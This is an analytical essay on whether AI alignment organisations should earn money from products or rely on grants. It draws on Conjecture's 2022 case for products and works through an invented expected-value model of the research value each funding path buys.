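# Should an alignment organisation earn money from products or remain a research nonprofit?

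## Where does the claim that products are worth it come from?

AI alignment is research on making advanced AI systems do what people intend. An alignment organisation exists mainly to do this research. Its staff may examine the internals of a language model to see how it arrives at its answers, test whether a model will deceive the people training it, or develop theories of how a system more capable than its makers could go wrong. The work is expensive because the researchers could earn high salaries at technology companies and many experiments need a lot of computing power. Little of the work produces anything a customer would buy.

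Some alignment organisations rely on grants, while others sell software and fund research with the proceeds. In April 2022 Conjecture, a London startup, made a specific case for selling products. Its founders expected products to be worth it because products would bring in more money, and they said a large enough grant offer would change their plans.

### Grants, equity and expected value

A nonprofit has no owners. In *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, the economist Luigi Zingales says that OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that had no shareholders and relied on large donations. A typical alignment nonprofit asks a foundation to cover a year or two of its costs. If the foundation's staff like the application, the nonprofit receives a grant, which it doesn't have to repay, and it applies again when the money runs out. The foundation takes no share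 of any profit, but it chooses which research to support and can attach conditions.

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. If a company fails, its investors usually lose what they put in. They accept this risk because one great success, when a company lists on a stock exchange or a larger firm buys it, can make up for the losses on many failures. So they look for companies that could grow very large, and a company that wants their money needs at least a believable prospect of selling something. Shares usually carry votes, so founders who sell enough of them can lose control.

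Money from a foundation or from investors can pay a researcher's salary equally well at first, but the foundation will later ask what the research found, while the investors will ask what the company might one day earn.

People who debate which route is better often compare expected values, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Value here means reducing extreme risk from AI, so money counts only through its effect on that risk. Suppose a lab can accept a guaranteed grant of $2 million or try a product that has a one-in-five chance of earning $20 million and otherwise earns nothing. The product's expected revenue is $4 million, twice the grant, but in four cases out of five the lab ends up with no money and does no research. Whether the product is the better choice can't be determined from expected revenue alone, because it depends on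 how much more good research $20 million buys than $2 million does.

The comparison should also include what would have happened without the product. If a product earns $3 million but donors would have given the lab $2 million had it stayed a nonprofit, the product has added only $1 million to the lab's funds.

### A for-profit alignment company

Conjecture, founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, announced itself on 8 April 2022 (Conjecture, 2022). Much of its early team came from EleutherAI, an online collective that built and released open-source language models. Conjecture planned to train and study models near the state of the art, to work on mechanistic interpretability (finding out what the internal parts of a neural network compute), and to host independent researchers pursuing their own ideas. It also assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive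 soon, which matters for the funding question because money raised slowly may come too late.

The company already had venture backing. Its investors included Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

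The founders wrote that, of the options they had considered, a for-profit company with products on the market served their goals best, because it would let them raise investment quickly and keep as much freedom as possible to expand the research. They also argued that a company that appeals to many investors has the bargaining power to pick those who support its mission, and can then offer alignment researchers years of security in which to develop their ideas. The announcement also offered pay to match the largest technology companies, which partly explains why they wanted so much money.

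Conjecture's founders kept complete control of the company. When readers asked about this in the comments under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, posted on the web forum LessWrong, the company said the founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and meant to keep it indefinitely, even if the company went public. Leahy held the only board seat and would have a triple vote if the board grew. This arrangement stops investors from ordering the founders to drop research, but it gives less protection when money runs low, because the founders still have to persuade somebody to invest again.

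The company had not decided what to sell. The founders mentioned an interface through which customers could use its models, interpretability tools, and a complete software service, but said the product might be something else. They did not intend to push the frontier of AI capabilities and did not think they needed to do so to make a profit. They said they would ask many researchers about a product's risks before releasing it. When Leahy defended products that weekend, the company had none to judge, so his claim was a forecast about what the team could build and sell.

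### The exchange between Perez and Leahy

The day after the announcement, Adam Shimi, an early member of staff, used *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022) to invite readers to question the company over the weekend of 9 and 10 April. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked why Leahy and his colleagues thought products would help at all. He gave three reasons for doubt: donor money seemed abundant, products take a lot of effort to build and maintain, and profitable products are especially likely to feed a race between AI developers.

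The doubt about donor money was reasonable in the spring of 2022. That February the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed mostly by Bankman-Fried, had announced plans to give away at least $100 million that year, and in principle up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included safe AI development. Leahy replied that this fund did not exist when Conjecture was starting out. He thanked two older funders, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, but said that funders like these imposed far greater hurdles and conditions than the Silicon Valley investors he had met. He said they were good at small and medium grants, whereas Conjecture had wanted a sum of roughly eight digits (at least $10 million) straight away, for unusual research by a team with no track record. Grant-makers were generally not interested in that, though Leahy thought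 this was changing.

He also said the founders might well have chosen differently if they had expected AGI later and venture capital had come with more conditions. They wanted to grow towards a billion dollars as fast as possible while keeping as much control as they could, and venture capital looked like the most likely way to do that.

This explains well enough why the founders had turned to investors in 2021 and early 2022. It is a weaker answer to Perez's question of why products made sense now that the Future Fund had arrived. Much of it is also about investment rather than products. The two are connected, since investors would probably not have backed a company with nothing to sell, but in April 2022 Conjecture's money came from investors, and no customer had yet paid for anything.

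Later events gave Leahy some support. In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022), Conjecture reported that it had prioritised established alignment funders when raising money, and that this had taken much longer than expected and kept senior staff from research. For a few months it had also shaped its research to be easy for funders to follow, which slowed the work down. It called alignment funding heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events"; FTX had collapsed that month. It said that, in hindsight, it should have started on products earlier and concentrated more on venture investors. Conjecture's difficulty does not show that grants were scarce in general, because this is one company's account and a funder with plenty of money may still reject a particular lab. The account does show that seeking grants takes up researchers' time, which Perez's question had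 left out.

Leahy argued that products would take little effort away from alignment work because teams largely independent of the machine-learning engineers would build them. Conjecture would concentrate on software as a service (programs that customers rent and use over the internet), built on top of its internal models. When another reader asked what share of the staff would work on products and on alignment, Leahy gave no figure and repeated this answer.

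Other replies in adamShimi's thread make the separation look less complete. Perez had also asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment lab. One difference, Leahy said, was that Conjecture trained its own large models, and he gave three reasons for doing so. Two concerned research: control over the conditions of an experiment, and access to properties that may appear only in models close to the state of the art. The remaining reason was that such models would help the company make better products. The plan for the first months was to build infrastructure and models and after that to try out product prototypes on them. The same machinery would serve both purposes, then, which saves money but also means that a product's needs could come to influence which models the company trains. Leahy's answer to Perez also dealt with engineers and left out the founders, whose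 attention no independent team can replace. By November Conjecture had begun to assemble a product team under a separate brand, Lemma Labs, and said the arrangement took no resources from research. (The company did not last as an alignment lab: according to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close.)

Leahy flatly rejected the doubt about racing. He argued that a profitable product did not have to speed anything up, because existing models could already do so much that the room for new products was practically unlimited. He said Conjecture would keep up with the general pace of progress without trying to lead it, and would compete on how reliably it could build and test product ideas. He thought even "competition" was the wrong word, since many more companies could do the same and all make large profits.

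The argument covers only the harm a company does by advancing the state of the art to beat its rivals, and leaves out what other people do when they see the profits. If money was as easy to make from language models as Leahy believed, each success would give investors another reason to pay for bigger ones. The more confident someone is about the revenue, the more seriously they have to take this risk. Conjecture also could not easily prove its restraint. Another participant, Ofer, quoted the company's website, which described it as an artificial general intelligence company, and asked how rivals would know that it was not competing with them. Leahy conceded that the wording was overzealous and promised to change it. He knew of no reliable way to signal a commitment not to compete beyond saying so in public and acting accordingly.

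### What "EV+" claims

In the middle of the reply about product effort, Leahy summarised the company's thesis as a startup: "We expect it to be EV+", meaning positive in expected value. The only reason he gave was that it "earns much more money than we would have had otherwise".

He then called this "a contingent truth, not an absolute one". He said the strategy would change if Open Philanthropy and FTX contracted Conjecture the next day to do alignment work for $200 million a year.

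Leahy's hypothetical contract, at $200 million a year, was enormous by the standards of the field. That was twice the minimum the Future Fund planned to give in 2022 to all its causes, which also included preventing pandemics and improving institutions, and about twice what the fund gave in its whole existence, according to the forum wiki entry *Future Fund*. In the same thread, a donor named Alexander Mont offered between $100,000 and $1 million for AI safety work, and Leahy suggested talking in private. The contract was at least 200 times as large as Mont's offer. It does fit the founders' ambitions. Leahy told a reader that in five years they wanted to be able to turn a billion dollars into many small research teams, and five years at $200 million comes to a billion.

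Leahy said that $200 million a year in grants would be enough, but he did not say that less would fail. The founders may have been willing to give up products for a much smaller sum. The exchange does not settle whether $20 million a year would have been enough, which matters because nobody was ever likely to offer a new lab $200 million a year, while $20 million was at least imaginable.

The short form "EV+" also packs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

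One part of the claim is that products bring an organisation more money than it would otherwise have had. Leahy stated this part directly, and it is the only part that the $200 million condition affects. A very large contract would change only how much money the company could have had without products, not how lucrative or risky the products are.

Another assumption is that more money brings more good research. Leahy took this largely for granted, though he also expected talent to limit the company's alignment work far more than anything else. If good researchers are scarce, extra money helps only as far as it finds, trains or keeps them. The company was planning an incubator for new researchers and offering high pay. Eight months later, Conjecture said that limited funding had led it to narrow its many research bets to a single agenda, which suggests that money was a constraint after all.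 But the company had raised money from well-known investors, and in the same document it judged that most of its efforts so far had not made meaningful progress on alignment. Eight months is a short time for a new lab, and no one can say what the same people would have done with more money or less.

The last claim is that products have small side effects. Within the organisation, they might pull people and goals away from research, and outside it, they might hasten dangerous AI. Leahy responded to these concerns with a plan for separate teams and an argument about room in the market. Both were reasonable for a company a few weeks old, but neither was yet evidence that the side effects would be small.

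A product might also reduce risk directly, if customers used it to make their AI systems safer. The interpretability tools on the founders' early list could have done this. Leahy did not base his argument for products on this, and the ordinary business software the company said it would focus on would not reduce risk in this way. For another organisation, it could be the main reason to sell products.

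Anyone who wants to apply the argument to another organisation has to answer questions that Leahy answered only with a forecast. How much do safety products earn after the costs of building and selling them, and what grants does the organisation give up or leave for others by selling? Does the money reach researchers, and do they keep working on the problems they came to work on? Will customers pay for work that reduces extreme risk, or only for work that makes a product more convenient? How much does one more successful AI company speed up the rest? How large would an offer of grants have to be, from how many funders and for how many years, before an organisation should turn its customers away?

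## How can the expected value of the two paths be compared?

Writing the claims behind Leahy's "EV+" as a sum makes it easier to find how much each one would have to change to alter the answer.

### The terms of the sum

Suppose a grant-funded organisation has a research budget of B0 a year. Let U(B) be the research value of a budget B, meaning how far the work it funds reduces extreme risk from AI. On the grants path, the organisation achieves U(B0).

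If the organisation sells products instead, its research budget is B1, the money left for research after paying to build and sell them. B1 is unknown beforehand and could be very large or close to zero, so the comparison uses its expected research value, E[U(B1)]. A share of that value, d (for diversion), is lost because founders, engineers or goals shift towards the product. If d is 0.2, the same budget yields 20% less research value than it would in a lab with nothing to sell.

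The product path also affects the world outside the organisation's own research. Customers may become safer by using the product (S). The foundation that would have supported the organisation can give its money to somebody else (F, for freed grants). And the product may speed up AI development and so add to the danger (H, for harm). The gain from choosing products is then

E[(1 − d) × U(B1)] + S + F − H − U(B0)

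and the organisation should sell products if the total is above zero.

All the terms have to be in the same unit, such as research value. H is then the amount of research value that faster AI development cancels out. Each term also depends on what would have happened otherwise. B0 is the grant money the organisation would actually have received, which may be much less than it asked for. If a rival would have launched the same safety tool six months later, S covers only those six months. H excludes any acceleration that other companies would have caused anyway.

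The expected value includes diversion because the amount of diversion can differ between outcomes. A product that earns a lot of money probably needs more of the founders' attention than one that fails in its first year.

### An invented example

Suppose a lab is sure to receive $3 million a year in grants if it remains a nonprofit. If it builds a product instead, there is a 20% chance that it will have $20 million a year for research and an 80% chance that it will have only $1 million. These numbers are invented, and real startups may do much better or worse. For now, let S, F and H be zero.

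The average research budget with products is $4.8 million (0.2 × $20 million + 0.8 × $1 million), which is 60% more than the grants.

If research value is proportional to money, the lab should build the product as long as the diverted fraction, d, is below 37.5%, the point at which (1 − d) × 4.8 falls to 3. If diversion happens only when the product succeeds, the limit rises to 45%.

Research value is probably not proportional to money, though. A lab hires its best candidates and runs its most promising experiments first, so the second $3 million usually buys less than the first. A simple model sets research value equal to the square root of the budget in millions of dollars, so a lab needs four times the money to do twice as much good. The grants are then worth √3, or 1.732. Even with no diversion, the product path is worth slightly less, at 0.2 × √20 + 0.8 × √1, or 1.694.

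The $20 million outcome brings twenty times as much money as the $1 million outcome, but it is now worth only about four and a half times as much. It also happens in only one case out of five. In the other four, the lab has given up $2 million a year that it would have used well.

The margin is tiny, however, so the result does not show that products are a worse choice in general. The product path would come out ahead if its chance of success were 22% instead of 20%, and nobody can forecast a startup's prospects that finely. The tipping point is about 21%, or between 10% and 11% in the proportional case. The product path would also come out just ahead if failure left the lab with $1.1 million instead of $1 million, whereas the good outcome would have to improve by about $1.7 million to have the same effect. A lab with steeply diminishing returns should therefore care a great deal about what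 happens if the product fails, especially whether its old funders would take it back. If they would restore the full $3 million, the product path would be worth 2.28 and would be easily the better choice.

The terms for effects outside the lab can reverse either result. In the proportional case, products are ahead by the equivalent of $1.8 million of research a year. Only a successful product is likely to speed up AI very much, so suppose all the harm falls in the 20% of cases where the product succeeds. H then reverses the answer if it cancels more than $9 million of the $20 million of research that success pays for. That is a lot of harm, but it is not out of the question if other companies rush to copy the product.

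In the square-root case, a small S is enough to make the product path match the nonprofit path. The two have equal expected value if a successful product's direct safety benefit is worth about 4% of the research it funds.

Freed grants can also make up the shortfall. The foundation still has the $3 million that the lab turned down, and F is large enough if about $130,000 of it each year goes to an equally good team that already has $3 million. In practice the foundation might redirect more of the money, which would make F one of the largest terms in the sum. But F is zero if the foundation has already funded every project it thinks worthwhile and leaves the money in the bank, and it is small if the next-best team is much weaker than the one that left.

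### The grant that would change the decision

In this calculation, Leahy's hypothetical contract was a very large B0. For the invented lab, we can work out the break-even value of B0, which is the certain yearly grant worth as much as the product path. The lab should accept any grant above that amount and refuse any below it.

In the proportional case with no diversion, the break-even grant is the average, $4.8 million. In the square-root case, it is about $2.87 million, the budget whose square root is 1.694. A foundation offering $3 million would narrowly persuade the second lab but not the first, although both have the same product and odds.

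If diversion is 20%, the first figure falls by a fifth, to $3.84 million. The second falls by more than a third, to about $1.84 million, because on a square-root curve losing 20% of the research value is equivalent to a 36% budget cut. Diversion does more harm where extra money adds little, because the lab gives up part of the research it would have done anyway in exchange for money it can't use very well.

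The break-even grant also depends on S, F and H. An organisation should require a larger grant to give up a product that makes its customers safer, and a smaller one to give up a product that intensifies a race.

### Which curve is right?

Economists use a number called curvature to describe how fast returns diminish. Trammell (2023) explains in *Against much financial risk tolerance* that curvature is 0 when value is proportional to money and 1 when value is logarithmic in money, so that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of value. Curvature is 0.5 when value grows with the square root of money. Estimates for how people value their own spending are usually well above 1, which is why most people sensibly refuse to bet their savings on a startup.

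People usually assume that a charity's returns to funding diminish. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* gives the theoretical reason, which is that an organisation takes its most cost-effective opportunities first. How quickly returns diminish depends mostly on what the organisation is short of. Leahy expected Conjecture to be short of talent. If a lab can find only two good researchers a year, further millions would achieve little once it has paid them and bought their computing power.

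*Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a small nonprofit with no connection to AI that campaigns against the Jones Act, a century-old American shipping law. Balsa wants $650,000, which it thinks would let it grow about as fast as is realistic over the next year. An unexpected $20 million, about thirty times as much, would not make it thirty times as useful.

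The square-root calculation doesn't fit every organisation. A commenter on *Returns functions and funding gaps* points out that an organisation that expects a large sum can take risks that it can't take if the same money arrives in small, unexpected amounts. Some research also has a high minimum price. If a lab's whole plan is to train a large model for $10 million, a $3 million grant may buy almost nothing, and a one-in-five chance of $20 million is its best option. Conjecture's founders seem to have thought they were in roughly this position when they asked for an eight-figure sum straight away. For a lab like that, each extra dollar at first achieves more than the last, so the square-root calculation is too cautious.

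Returns should diminish more slowly across a field of many teams than within any one team, because donors can move on to the next team once one has all the money it can use. An Open Philanthropy employee made this argument in reply to Trammell, using the example of cash transfers to poor households. In the example, each household's benefit from money is logarithmic. A charity sends its first million to the region where people are poorest and transfers are cheapest, then splits the second million between that region and the next-poorest, and so on. No household receives so much that most of the money does little good, so the curvature of the charity's overall returns can be far below 1.

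Open Philanthropy had also estimated the curvature for GiveWell's recommended global health charities at about 0.38, which means that spending 10% more in a year makes the last dollar about 3.8% less effective. Trammell doubted that this figure was right for decisions about risk. It measures the effect of one funder spending more while everything else stays the same, but when one funder has more money, other funders and the poor themselves tend to have more too. He thought the relevant curvature was probably much higher.

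Bed nets are a poor guide to alignment research. For AI safety, the most explicit figure comes from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which models how a single funder controlling all the money for AI risk should spend it. In the model, research grows with yearly spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling spending produces only 23% more research, compared with 41% under a square root. Returns therefore diminish faster than under a square root, even though the figure covers the whole field, where the argument about many teams would suggest that they diminish more slowly.

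It is hard to know how much weight to give this estimate. Cook, who supplied the parameters, wrote that he thought about each one for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. His 90% range for the power was 0.1 to 0.6. In the invented example, with no diversion, products beat grants if the power is above about 0.54, so either option could come out ahead within his range.

The table applies four curves to the invented product, with its average of $4.8 million a year.

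| How research value grows with the budget | Break-even grant, no diversion | Break-even grant, 20% diversion |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | $4.80 million | $3.84 million |
| Power of 0.62 (the global health estimate) | $3.26 million | $2.28 million |
| Square root | $2.87 million | $1.84 million |
| Power of 0.3 (Cook's guess for AI safety) | $2.34 million | $1.11 million |

There is some evidence that extra funding for the field had steeply diminishing returns in the recent past. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that the foundation had too few staff to evaluate grants, and that when it looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones ready for funding. Cook and Corlouer noticed the same bottlenecks in 2022 but thought returns might improve, since grant-makers can help start new projects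 and hire more people to assess them. An essay in the newsletter The Counterfactual argues that the fortunes now coming out of AI companies are too large for these measures to be enough, and that scaling up the existing fellowships and research groups would not use the money well.

These observations conflict less than they seem to. In any one year there are few good teams, so a donor who tries to double spending within that year will get poor value, but new teams can form over several years. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (Christiano, 2013) draws this distinction between the short run and the long run: someone who has thought of only one good use for a million dollars will waste much of a second million if they have to spend it at once, but will do better after time to think.

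Theory can't settle the matter either. Trammell has a simple model in which every extra unit of spending removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 80% and each unit halves it, the first unit removes 40 percentage points and the second only 20, so returns diminish fast. If each unit removes a hundredth of the risk, the first two are worth almost the same. The model allows returns to diminish at any rate, depending on how hard the problem is, and people who work on alignment disagree about how hard it is.

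For a single lab that is short of good researchers, it seems more sensible to guess that value grows with roughly the square root of money, or more slowly. Treating value as proportional to money suits a lab that can pass its surplus on to others, or one with many strong candidates it can't afford to hire.

### Why a donor can take a gamble that a lab should refuse

Tomasik (2013) recommended that donors be roughly neutral about risk when giving to large charities that can easily expand, but averse to risk when giving to small, new ones. For a similar reason, a donor and a lab can disagree about whether the same product is worth the risk.

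If other funders spend $200 million a year on alignment research and the whole field follows Cook's steep curve, adding $3 million for certain increases the field's research value slightly. A 20% chance of adding $20 million, with $1 million otherwise, produces an average increase about 56% larger. This is close to the 60% difference between the average sums, because even a steep curve is nearly straight over such a small range. The result holds only if the $20 million goes wherever in the field it does the most good. If the lab that earned the money spends it all internally, its own shortage of researchers limits what the money can achieve.

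A donor can also back many gambles at once. Suppose ten labs each have the invented product and the square-root curve, and their products succeed or fail independently. If each lab keeps its own earnings, each gets 1.694 on average and would have been better off with the grant. If they pool their earnings and share them equally, each gets about 2.11, which is 22% more than the grant is worth. Someone has to move the money from the labs that succeed to those that fail, and an ordinary startup has no obligation to do so. A founder who has promised to give away most of a fortune could do it, or a foundation that owns shares in all ten labs.

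Large foundations sometimes value gambles at close to their average payoff. The same fundraising letter that Zvi reproduces includes a calculation by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). By the standard its global health and wellbeing teams apply, the foundation would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of ending the Jones Act ten years early. A foundation that makes hundreds of grants can accept a 99% chance of getting nothing from one of them, but Balsa couldn't rely on the same odds to fund its salaries.

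Christiano thought this made startups an unusually good opportunity for altruists. A normal founder has too much of their wealth in one company and can't easily sell the risk, because buyers suspect that a founder who wants to sell knows something bad or will stop working so hard. Ordinary people therefore avoid some ventures that are good on average. An altruist whose winnings would join a large pool of donations has less reason to avoid them. This argument holds for people who found companies in order to give the profits away. It applies less well to a founder who means to spend the profits on one lab, because that lab's budget is the whole pool, and doubling it may fall far short of doubling the lab's value.

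The pool also protects a donor only against bad luck that strikes one company at a time. Trammell gives the example of a billionaire who divides a fortune among 1,000 managers. Managing only a thousandth of the money doesn't justify being reckless, because the managers all invest in the same markets and will lose together. Startups are especially exposed to this shared risk because they tend to boom and fail with the stock market. He pointed to 2022, when FTX collapsed in the same year that cryptocurrencies crashed and Meta and Asana, two companies behind much of Open Philanthropy's money, lost most of their value. If the ten labs in the example all succeed or fail together, pooling doesn't help and each is back to 1.694.

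Alignment organisations may now face this kind of risk. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the main safety funders have much of their wealth in AI, and according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the next large wave of grants depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. If so, the "certain" $3 million is uncertain too.

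Product revenue protects a lab from a crash only if its customers would keep buying. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crash that wipes out the lab's grants. If customers keep paying through the crash, the value of the grant path in the square-root case falls to 1.56, while the product path stays at 1.69. But an AI safety product's customers may well be AI companies, or firms with budgets for AI. If the crash wipes out their payments too, both paths lose a tenth of their value and grants stay slightly ahead. Another of Chen's commenters wondered whether this protection would matter much, since money for AI safety might be worth less if AI had stalled.

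All these calculations treat a one-in-five chance of doing some amount of good as worth a fifth as much as doing it for certain. Not every philosopher accepts this. Buchak shows in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that someone who is averse to risk in the good they do, or to gambles whose odds are unknown, can have good reason to split their giving among several organisations instead of choosing the most promising one. A new product's odds of success are largely unknown. A founder who shares either attitude should want more than a slightly positive expected value before giving up a grant.

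### When the money arrives

A grant can pay for research this year, while a product usually has to be built before anyone buys it. Money that comes after the decisive period in AI development is too late to help. The invented example left out this delay by comparing one typical year of grants with one typical year of products.

To account for the delay, suppose that the product pays for no research during its first three years and then brings in an average of $4.8 million a year. Suppose also that each year carries a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives and further research stops mattering. The chance that research still matters after three years is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. In the proportional case, this makes the product path worth as much as $3.5 million a year starting now, which is still more than the grant, though diversion of 15% would make it worth less. If the yearly chance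 is 15%, the figure drops to $2.95 million and the grant is worth more, even with no diversion or diminishing returns.

Investors can fill some of the gap. Conjecture spent venture capital on research from the start, and its founders expected investors to pay faster than foundations. If they do, short timelines are a reason to prefer venture capital to grants, though they are also a reason not to wait for customers. Grants are not always quick. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* notes that many of the company's newly rich employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But investors who fund three years of research will want to see a product by the end.

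Researchers who model the timing of donations agree that shorter AI timelines call for faster spending, but not on how much faster. In most of the scenarios that Cook and Corlouer tried, funders should have been spending between 5% and 35% of their capital a year, but in 2022 they were spending at most 3%. The 35% figure was for a world in which AGI was likely by about 2030 and hard to make safe. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model, in which the best rate never goes above 5%, even if AGI is very near. Its author calls the model wrong but possibly still useful.

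Some people think money could be worth more later than it is now. In the 2026 Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for holding most philanthropic money until AI systems are rapidly improving AI. Investments might have grown between 10 and 100 times by then. AI systems might also do the work of researchers, so a donor could expand a project without hiring anyone. If that happened, the shortage of talent that makes a lab's returns to funding diminish so quickly would largely disappear, and $20 million could buy close to twenty times as much research as $1 million. A lab that expects this has a reason to build a product now, even if it can't use the revenue well today.

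Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* recommends the opposite, that a large donor give away 30–50% of its current budget before the end of 2029, rather than the roughly 5% MacAskill's draft had suggested. One reason is that waiting could shrink the donor's share of total funding. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has become $10 billion, other donors' AI fortunes will have grown tenfold too, and the $10 billion might be 1% of what everyone gives. Early money also creates organisations, which need years to work out what to do and to earn trust. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that some decisions about AI regulation will be over before 2028, so money spent then will be too late to influence them.

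Timelines may also turn out to be long. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, if full automation of AI research takes until the 2040s, the safety community will have had about twenty more years to gather resources and understand the problem, but it may lack good ways to spend the money. Profits from a lab that had spent those years building a business would then add less, because the rest of the community would also have plenty of money.

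Manifund's side of the dispute seems more correct for most labs. The Forethought researchers themselves think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill worries that it fails altogether if learning to spend money well takes years of practice that AI can't shorten. A lab that puts its best people on a product until 2029 misses those years of practice, and the revenue can't replace them.

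## How much money do safety products bring in?

The invented lab had a one-in-five chance of getting $20 million a year for research. It is hard to say how realistic that is, because companies that sell AI safety products often announce how much money they have raised but rarely publish what customers pay them or how much they spend on research.

A lab's funding, revenue and profit can be very different. Suppose a lab raises $10 million from investors. Over the next year it earns $3 million from customers, spends $5 million on building and selling its product, and spends $2 million on alignment research. The press will report the $10 million, but the product has lost $2 million, the company has lost $4 million overall, and investors have paid for all the research. At this rate the $10 million will last two and a half years.

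During that time, the lab has a research budget of $2 million a year. After that, the research stops unless revenue rises to $7 million or investors put in more money. B1, the research budget on the product path, therefore depends at first on what investors hope for and later on customers. Outsiders know a fair amount about the early budget but very little about the later one.

### What startup founders end up with

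The best data on startups concern what founders receive at exit, usually when the company goes public, sells itself to a larger firm or closes. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) compares twenty years of cash rewards to founders of venture-backed companies with what they would have earned in safe salaried jobs. The founders had accepted salaries below the market rate in return for shares. Those shares brought them $5.8 million on average, but almost three-quarters got nothing at exit, and a few got more than a billion dollars.

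Outcomes for founders look worse in newer and larger data. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) used company filings and commercial databases to follow about 96,000 American startups and 180,000 founders from 1987 to 2021. 84% of founders received nothing. In 74% of cases the whole founding team got nothing, because the company failed or because investors took all the proceeds of a poor sale. When a company did well enough to pay its founders, each founder had a 38% chance of having left too early to benefit. The top 2% of founders received 80% of all the money.

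Success in the invented example was far more evenly spread than this. If the lab's average research budget stays at $4.8 million and its minimum at $1 million, but the rest is divided as unequally as founders' payoffs, the lab has $1 million in 84% of cases, about $6.4 million in 14%, and about $153 million in 2%. If research value is proportional to money, the break-even grant doesn't change. On the square-root curve, it falls from $2.87 million to about $2.1 million, because nearly two-thirds of the average budget now comes from the 2% of cases where the lab has $153 million a year, more than a single lab can use well.

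Individual founders face the same problem with their own money. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that a risk-neutral person should give up as much as $460,000 a year in salary for a founder's chance at a payout. Someone with a curvature of 1, who values each doubling of wealth equally, should give up at most $60,000. At a curvature of 2, Hall and Woodward estimated that the gamble is worth only slightly more than zero. As Christiano argued, a founder who plans to give the winnings to a large field has reason to be closer to risk-neutral, but one who also has living expenses to cover may be less willing to take the risk.

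Founders' payoffs are an imperfect guide to research budgets, because a company can employ alignment researchers for years and still leave its founders with worthless shares. Venture capital paid for Conjecture's early research, which did not depend on a good exit. One founder's departure also matters less to a lab than to the founder, so the 74% figure is a fairer measure of failure here than the 84%.

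The figures are too optimistic for an alignment organisation for two other reasons. First, they cover only companies that had already raised venture capital, which many labs with a product idea never will. Second, most founders in the data could switch to whatever sold best, but an alignment lab may rule out the most profitable products because they would make AI more dangerous. Even if the lab does make money, someone still has to choose to spend it on research.

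### When charities start businesses

A nonprofit lab that adds a product to its existing work may have more in common with other charities than with a Silicon Valley startup. Many American charities tried to earn money this way in the 1990s and early 2000s. The most quoted figures come from William Foster and Jeffrey Bradach, who interviewed the managers of a varied group of these charities for the *Harvard Business Review*. *Social Sector Business Ventures* (Cohen, Kohl and Van, 2008) reports their finding that 71% of the businesses had failed to earn a profit, and that half of the charities that did claim a profit had not fully counted their indirect costs. So at most 29% of the businesses were profitable, and no more than about 15% claimed a profit after counting all their costs.

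Indirect costs can be much larger than managers think. *Should Nonprofits Seek Profits?* (Foster, 2005) describes a youth organisation that hired young people to make salad dressing. It sold each bottle for $3.50 and believed that production cost $3.15. With unused ingredients and managers' salaries included, each bottle cost $90. An alignment lab could make the same mistake by counting its cloud bill and product engineers but leaving out the hours senior researchers spend on calls with customers.

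Other surveys from the period were more encouraging. Cohen and colleagues cite two in which between half and two-thirds of charities' businesses were making a profit or breaking even, and Unzueta (2004), in *The Profitable Nonprofits*, reported that almost half of revenue-seeking nonprofits were profitable. Since 56% of new small businesses in the United States fail within four years, Cohen and colleagues thought charities might be quite capable competitors. They also warned that they knew little about how the responses to one important survey were collected. For a lab that wants to fund research, "profitable or breaking even" is too generous a category, because a business that breaks even takes up some of the managers' attention and adds nothing to the research budget.

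Profit may not reach the mission either. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a study in which Rebecca Tekula examined the tax forms of 700 social service organisations in New York County from 2000 to 2005. On average they had budgets of $19 million and earned about $1 million from businesses unrelated to their missions. As that income rose, the share of each donated dollar that went to services fell. Tekula observed that the organisations were reinvesting the profits elsewhere instead of in their services. The tax forms show that a charity can have a profitable sideline for years without the money going to its main work, but they can't show that the businesses caused the inefficiency, since badly run charities may also be more inclined to start them.

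A lab selling software has an advantage over a charity selling salad dressing, because serving one more customer costs very little. Charities also took on costs that a lab would avoid. Foster notes, for instance, that wanting to hire disadvantaged people can make a charity less competitive. But an alignment lab may publish findings that a competitor would keep secret, and its best people probably joined to do research and have never sold anything. Cohen and colleagues collected advice from 21 publications on charities' businesses, and the two conditions mentioned most often were enough capital and thorough planning. Their review covers opinions rather than results, but a lab can at least check whether it has enough capital before it begins.

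### What is known about AI safety companies

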